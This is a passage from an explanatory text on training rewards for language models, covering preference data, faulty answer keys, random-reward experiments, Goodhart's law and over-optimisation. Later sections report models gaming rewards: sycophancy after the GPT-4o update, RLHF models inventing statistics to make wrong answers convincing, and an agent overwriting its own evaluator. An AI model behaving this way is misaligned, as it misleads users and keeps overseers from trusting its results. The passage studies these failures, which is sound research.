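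Reuse can make the checker cheaper over time. Suppose each training run needs 100,000 new labels at $0.40 each, while the 1,000 tasks at $200 each can be reused for many runs, with $10,000 of auditing and repair per run. After n runs, the labels have cost $40,000n and the checker has cost $200,000 + $10,000n, so the checker becomes cheaper in the seventh run. If the labels came from experts at $15 each, it would be cheaper in the first.

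The whole calculation assumes that both rewards would train an equally good policy, which depends on the quality of the data behind them.

### Choosing preference data

More labels do not reliably produce a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by AI models. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unselected pairs to a small starting set produced almost no improvement. But a carefully selected set of 290,000 pairs was enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to outscore the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

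In each round of selection, annotators labelled some pairs, and the team trained a reward model and looked for pairs similar to those the model had judged wrongly. Language models then labelled these pairs, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the resulting reward models helped to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

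Human annotators made the largest difference. In one round, filtering the new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants under detailed guidelines. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain probably isn't.

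A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce a better policy, but Skywork's new 8-billion-parameter reward model did. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training against it, compared with 34.4 after training against the better of two older reward models.

Skywork's budgeting example assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a language model and $0.01 to filter a pair automatically. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for 50,000 human labels, 250,000 model labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs. The human labels would take up half the budget and make up about 3% of the data.

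Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, reached a similar conclusion about the data for direct preference optimisation. They scored the pairs in five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences, though some of the disagreements are the reward model's mistakes rather than labelling errors. They then combined the better pairs from all five into a dataset 30% smaller than the best single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by the reward model's scores alone was not enough, so they also had to consider the quality of the prompts.

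Selecting preference pairs has a drawback that benchmark scores may not reflect. Skywork's annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and threw out pairs they could not decide. That removes careless labels but also many of the questions on which people want different things. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs may be very good at clear cases but have learned little about less clear ones.

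### Labels that go stale

A preference label becomes less useful as the policy changes, even though it still accurately records what someone chose. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their labels at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips and had no new labels to correct it.

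For language models, following Lambert's advice to label the current model's outputs means collecting data repeatedly, as Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2. A batch can be wasted if the training software isn't ready when it arrives, because the data may be out of date by the time the team can use it. Vendors schedule their workers weeks in advance, so a team can't easily postpone a delivery. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model used.

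An answer key doesn't go stale in this way, but it can be wrong from the start.

### Wrong reference answers

Errors in answer keys and reference solutions are common even in well-known datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on individual steps of maths solutions. Annotation errors affected 62% of a sample of tasks that required turning questions into database queries.

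Test suites have similar faults. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. According to 硅星人Pro, an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. The rate among the rest could be different, but developers buy many training tasks of the same form, and those may have similar faults.

The harm from a wrong answer key depends on whether the policy ever produces the key's answer. If a typing error changes a key from 77 to 7,712, no output will match it, every sample scores zero, and the group only wastes computing time. If the key is 78 because its author counted 1 as a prime, a policy that sometimes makes the same mistake will earn a reward for it. When one answer in a group of eight is 78, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives every correct answer −0.38.

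Repeating the question doesn't average this error out, because the key is wrong in the same way every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's own wrong answers as keys. The model did worse the more wrong keys the dataset contained, and it lost 9.0 points on MATH-500 when every key was wrong. While preparing the data, the researchers found that 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right. These had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

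A developer can therefore use the policy to find bad answer keys. When many samples agree with each other but not with the key, a person should check the problem. Automatically replacing the key with the majority answer would be risky, because this pattern also appears when a model makes a common mistake.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Even with a perfect key, a task teaches the policy nothing unless a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. If the policy passes a task with probability p and attempts it G times, the chance of such a group is

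1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% or 98% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% or 70% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

Interviews by Barber and Denain suggest that buyers follow roughly this logic. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the hardest may become learnable as the policy improves. The same person suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Nearly every group still provides a signal at that rate, so the reason for discarding the task must be that the policy learns more from harder ones.

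This makes the price per task misleading. If only a quarter of a batch is at the right difficulty for a particular policy, $200 per task becomes $800 per useful task. A developer with a weaker or stronger policy could find a different quarter useful. Tasks also become less useful as the policy learns them, which reduces the savings from reuse in the break-even calculation. A task with a pass rate of 0% might be impossible.

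### What gets left out

When a developer keeps only tasks that a program can check, the policy trains on a narrower range of tasks. In the Skywork collection's first-stage data, coding makes up 32.7%, maths 7.5% and reasoning 2.2%. Even if a program could check every one of those prompts, the remaining 58%, mostly requests for information or advice, would need another source of reward. The collection comes from public datasets, so these shares don't show what users typically ask for.

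The narrowing also happens within a subject. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many programs may pass the same tests while some involve better engineering decisions. All of these programs earn the same reward. Another said that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which may be why demand is shifting towards office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder expected that shift because labs look for tasks that are valuable and quantifiable.

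Adding office software widens the range of training tasks, but the copies have to behave like the real software. A researcher complained that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. A policy trained on a buggy clone may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have.

### The dispute over random rewards

All of this assumes that better keys and tasks lead to better training, which one widely discussed experiment appeared to challenge. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the right answers. Random rewards go to right and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero and the policy should not improve on average.

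The team's explanation involves clipping, which limits each update in both GRPO and PPO. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can block decreases in that token's probability but not increases.

Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the pushes would cancel out without clipping. Clipping leaves a slight tendency to strengthen the model's most common behavior, which *Spurious Rewards* calls a clipping bias in its 2026 conference version. If that behavior happens to produce right answers, strengthening it will raise the model's score. This could explain why random rewards raised scores in Qwen models but often not in others, including Llama.

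A second explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test questions. MATH-500 is public, so the internet text used for pretraining may have included its problems and solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this with newly generated calculation problems that could not have been in that text. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

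That is good evidence that random rewards don't teach general mathematical skill. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because calculation problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Habits that help with geometry may be useless for a long calculation.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change.

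Other critics doubt the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, such as one with worked examples. As in Lv and colleagues' experiment, part of the gain may only reflect learning to present answers in the expected form. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, estimates that this accounts for about 15 points of every gain. The summary uses an earlier version of the paper, in which training with true rewards gained 28.8 points.

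| Reward | Reported gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.8 | about 15 |
| Only wrong answers | 24.6 | about 10 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 5 |
| Any answer in a box | 16.4 | about 0 |

On these estimates, random rewards produced about a third of the benefit of true ones, rather than three-quarters. A single accuracy score on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the remaining 5 points may be partly due to chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which training with random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

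A more recent experiment shows that random rewards can have a large effect even when the training data contains no real questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before each string, accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the strings without the instruction produced sharply different results. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

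The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens and random rewards. According to the paper, the instruction prompts behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates make that behaviour more usable. This explanation fits the clipping account and the complaint about low starting scores. It doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can also recall familiar answers without this training.

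These explanations can all be partly true. Clipping could cause the model to change, its existing habits could determine how it changes, and leaked questions or a poor starting prompt could make the result look like a large gain in ability. Results on the calculation problems suggest that the model still needs correct rewards to improve steadily on material it has not seen.

A higher score for Qwen on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that the current answer keys are good. A developer deciding whether to pay for better ones would learn more by training the same model again with random rewards and comparing the two trained versions on questions written after the model's pretraining. The extra run takes computing time but requires no new labels, answer keys or graders.

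## Over-optimising a reward learned from preferences

Good preference data does not prevent over-optimisation, because training can push the policy towards kinds of output that nobody has compared. The reward model's score is only a proxy for the result the designer wants, and people knew long before language models that proxies fail when optimised too hard.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart:

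- **Regressional (selection on noise).** The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the top scorers include many with lucky errors. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets worse players than their height suggests.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. An answer of one page may be better than one of a single line, while an answer of twenty pages is worse than either.
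- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial (deliberate gaming).** Someone who knows the proxy manipulates it. A shop buys five-star reviews.

Selection on noise is the mildest of these. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The average true score of outputs with proxy score s is then

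s × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, outputs that score 2 on the proxy have an average true score of 1, and outputs that score 4 have an average true score of 2. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but a higher proxy score still means a better output on average. A fall in the true score must therefore have another cause.

For example, the noise might not be normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true scores, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good outputs. It shows that the proxy and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs. The errors may also depend on the output, as in the extremal case. Gao and colleagues think this dependence was the main reason true scores fell in their experiments.

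### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies can never mislead. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the first reward, and J₂(π) is the same quantity under the second. The rewards are unhackable if no change from one policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, such a change raises the score but makes the result worse.

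One example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is one point for each room it cleans, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because the one missing room can't outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

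This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. The second has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem shows that this happens very generally. If policies can randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy. A designer can mix these two policies in any proportion by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow. For any other policy, one mixture earns the same proxy reward and one earns the same true reward. If these mixtures differ,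 a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. The pair is therefore unhackable only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where some useful unhackable proxy always exists. This exception does not cover language models, because they draw their tokens at random and training can adjust the probabilities by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend validating the trained policy separately before deployment.

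The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Yet fully optimising the two-room proxy would produce a good result, a robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than the starting policy under the true reward. A robot that begins by cleaning each room half the time earns a true reward of 1.5, and optimising the two-room proxy would raise that to at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. Under this definition, whether a reward model is hackable depends on how far its errors grow under optimisation,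 and finding that out takes an experiment.

### The summaries experiment

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using reinforcement learning (PPO). Each policy had a different KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed stronger optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the original posters.

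Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that the labellers liked more. As optimisation increased, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The team published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. For a post whose reference summary described a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries reuse the same words for unrelated problems. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and in nearly all of them someone has rejected a "reasonable compromise". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

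Many of the over-optimised policy's summaries end with "pls halp", and a separate test suggests a possible reason. The team added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the summary with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about a quarter of the time. The over-optimised policy had trained against a different version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but a similar flaw in that version could have led the policy to add pleas for help.

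### ROUGE on the same task

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a computed score that counts the words and short phrases a summary shares with a reference. They compared it with three reward models using best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. A fixed model generates n outputs for a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, with n up to 2,048. Labellers judged the summaries selected by ROUGE and by each reward model.

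Optimising summaries for ROUGE made their quality peak sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than optimising for any of the reward models. ROUGE counts words accurately, so it fails entirely because the number of words a summary shares with a reference summary is an imperfect measure of its quality.

ROUGE agreed with labellers less often as the summaries improved. When both summaries came from a model trained by imitation, ROUGE scored the one labellers preferred higher about 57% of the time. When both came from a policy trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of these harder pairs, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (60%, with a standard error of 6 points).

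The comparison covers only fairly mild optimisation. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 2,048 summaries gives about 6.6, while the most heavily optimised PPO policy had a KL divergence of 250. PPO does use more KL for the same increase in score, and labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average reward to be about equally good. Still, the ROUGE experiment does not show how the reward models would have compared with ROUGE under much stronger optimisation.

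### Over-optimisation curves

Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation is expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

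They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the true score follows

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

For reinforcement learning, it follows

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The starting policy scores zero. Roughly, *a* measures how quickly the true score rises at first, and *b* measures how quickly the proxy diverges from the true score. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method, so values fitted to one formula can't be used in the other.

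If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2.

| d | KL divergence | Outputs to choose from (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n achieves three-quarters of the possible gain with six outputs per prompt. Losing all of that gain would take 24 million outputs per prompt, more than anyone would pay to generate, so best-of-n is hard to over-optimise badly by accident.

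Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Its curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and returns to zero at d = 7.39. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a. Cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak to d = 4.48 and raise it by about a third, to 1.79.

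Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is known to be flawed near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula comes from a theory of how reward models fail, so both could be inaccurate outside the range of the experiments. In particular, the team warns that its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

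Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team tried only these two policy sizes.

Because the true score was a model's output, the curves measure how far a reward model diverges from the model that supplied its labels. They can't show whether those labels reflect what people want. The gold model and the proxies were also built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. If they do, the true score could keep rising after people start to find the answers worse.

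### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described them well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

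Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat alignment as choosing the best of many responses whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

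σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the labels give information about at most 2pM relevant ones. Even a perfect ranking of those could only identify the best of them, and the best of N normal draws is about √(2 · log N) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise this limit.

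With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 7.6. A developer can't use this number directly, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures and much of the KL divergence under PPO comes from changes that don't affect quality. The more useful lesson is that the sensible amount of optimisation grows very slowly with the amount of data.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, and smaller reward models learned from M of its comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The best true score that each could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data raises it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), while a straight line fitted far worse (0.571). The strongly diminishing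 returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when the team sampled noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones.

Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n selection and by reweighting a fixed pool of responses, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Their study, like the DPO study, used a model as the judge, so the human judgements from 2020 remain important evidence that the curve is not limited to simulated preferences.

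### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

When people provide the labels, a policy can exploit their mistakes as well as the reward model's. In an early example, a robot hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly learned that the evaluators approved of this view.

Sycophancy arises in much the same way. If raters sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, training can amplify that slight preference until the model habitually agrees with users.

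On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then handled most ChatGPT conversations. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

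Changing how rewards are weighted can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and a second reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores it 0.5 points above. If the second reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.14. Raising that share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training starts to favour it.

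The thumbs data may not be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself. But it is plausible that the thumbs data contributed, because a thumbs-up comes from the person whose opinion the reply has just confirmed, whereas a hired labeller usually judges answers to somebody else's question.

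In OpenAI's tests before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The user trial was very unlikely to catch this problem because it measured approval, which the new reward had also encouraged.

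### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge short programs and answers to questions about long passages, all under time limits. They also measured how RLHF changed those judgments by comparing each model before and after training in three settings. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and supporting arguments, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The third column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

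| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply getting careless.

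The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the questions, they invented statistics or selected quotations that seemed to support their choice, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on a handful of tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite, but evaluators could easily see where it went wrong.

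The programming experiment used a computed reward because there was too little human data to train a reward model for code. The reward imitated the evaluators' habit of trying a few simple inputs. As a control, the team also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which supports the explanation that flaws in the reward caused the deception.

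Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. They reviewed the set-up of all three settings but attempted a replication in only one, where they corrected the problems and found no support for the original claim. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

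Their criticism is about how the models came to behave this way, and evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The study is therefore good evidence that optimised outputs can fool reasonably careful people, but a poor estimate of how large the increase would be in a well-run RLHF project.

### How well KL penalties work

The usual defence is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested it by training with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the true score unchanged. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

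A penalty of this kind can prevent a collapse, but a developer still needs an outside check, such as the human labels that Meta collected for AdLlama, to find the peak.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, one output in a million has an error above 1,000, and the average error of these outputs is 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time adds about 20 points to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08, because the other 99% of its outputs are distributed as before.

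The policy can achieve this with an even smaller KL divergence if the errors are rarer and larger. If one in every 100,000 outputs has an error above 1 million, the policy still gains about 20 points, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015. The proxy reward can rise without limit in this way while the typical output stays the same. With normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of 0.08 could raise the reward by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

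Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that there is no upper limit on how valuable an output can be.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a chat model, but were harder to interpret on random tokens. The smaller model's scores on random tokens also looked roughly normal. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of outputs had used the best sequence they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. Catastrophic failure through heavy tails therefore looks unlikely for these models, though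 the search may have missed better sequences.

Light tails don't guarantee safety on their own, because the theorem also requires errors to be unrelated to quality. Reward models that overvalue length or confidence violate that condition. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true scores fell even though nothing suggests that the proxies had heavy tails, which is consistent with systematic errors causing most of the decline in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 is bounded, but a policy can still exploit its mistakes.

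### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score, so an output that exploits a quirk of one model usually gains little. In two studies cited by Aouad and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

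The formula for selection on noise shows why an ensemble can help only so much. Suppose true scores have a variance of 1, and each reward model's independent error also has a variance of 1. The models also share an error with a variance of 0.5 because they learned from the same labels. With one model, 40% of a high score comes from the true score. Averaging five models raises this to 59%, but adding more models can't raise it above 67%.

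Fresh labels correct the errors that appear as the policy moves into new territory. In the version that Gao and colleagues analyse, a developer stops after a short distance, collects comparisons of the new outputs, trains a new reward model and continues. If a total distance d consists of k equal rounds, their formula becomes

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at a true score of 1.36, at d = 2.72. Four rounds of that length would reach a true score of 5.44, four times as much, if a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Even then, new labels don't reduce selection on noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with a.

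It seems too optimistic to assume that every round of retraining the reward model helps equally. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

New labels also have to come from people who can judge the new outputs. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, readers accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. Asking the same readers for more labels under the same three-minute limit would mostly reward the arguments that had fooled them. Giving them more time or an answer key would do more to correct the reward.

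## Over-optimising a computed reward

Giving people more time to judge doesn't help when a script computes the reward, and some researchers have argued that no such help is needed. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that claims RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite a training method whose developers call exact matching against an answer key unhackable.

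A compiler rejects invalid code however convincing it looks, but a reward based on compiling can still be over-optimised. The designer wanted a program that works, and valid code may do something else. GRPO makes whatever the checker accepts more likely, so it reinforces a wrong output that earns full marks as much as a right one.

### Three different failures

Some checkers accept outputs that break the rule they are meant to enforce. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes short, realistic bugs of this kind, such as a maths checker that grades the first number in a response, regardless of the final answer. Language models used as checkers can also accept bad outputs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers submitted responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average and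 GPT-4o 14.6%. When the researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:".

Other checkers have no bugs to fix but measure only part of the goal. In a logic benchmark, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained with RLVR learned to list labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

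An agent, meaning a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps, may also be able to change the check itself. A computed reward is supposed to come from a fixed procedure, but if the agent can write to the folder that holds the tests, it can earn the reward by rewriting them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its own evaluator during training. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems.

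A bug in the reward code can be patched, but a reward that measures only part of the goal needs to be replaced with a different rule. Preventing tampering requires isolating the grader from the agent, because better tests won't help if the agent can replace them.

Exploitable checks are common. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker with several tries found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on the first try for 18.4% of the tasks. Unlike this attacker, a policy in training does not deliberately search for flaws in a check, and it will find one only under certain conditions.

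### When a policy can exploit an error

Call any feature of an output that makes the checker accept it a trigger. Suppose a fraction f of the policy's outputs to some question contain the trigger. The checker accepts those outputs at rate t and the others, the honest attempts, at rate h. The average reward is then f·t + (1 − f)·h. Before any division by the standard deviation, an output with the trigger has an average advantage of

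t − [f·t + (1 − f)·h] = (1 − f)(t − h)

Outputs that contain the trigger make up a fraction f of the sample, so their combined push on the policy is f(1 − f)(t − h), where t is the reward for the trigger and h is the reward for honest work. This push is positive only if the policy already produces the trigger sometimes (f > 0) and the trigger earns a higher reward than honest work (t > h).

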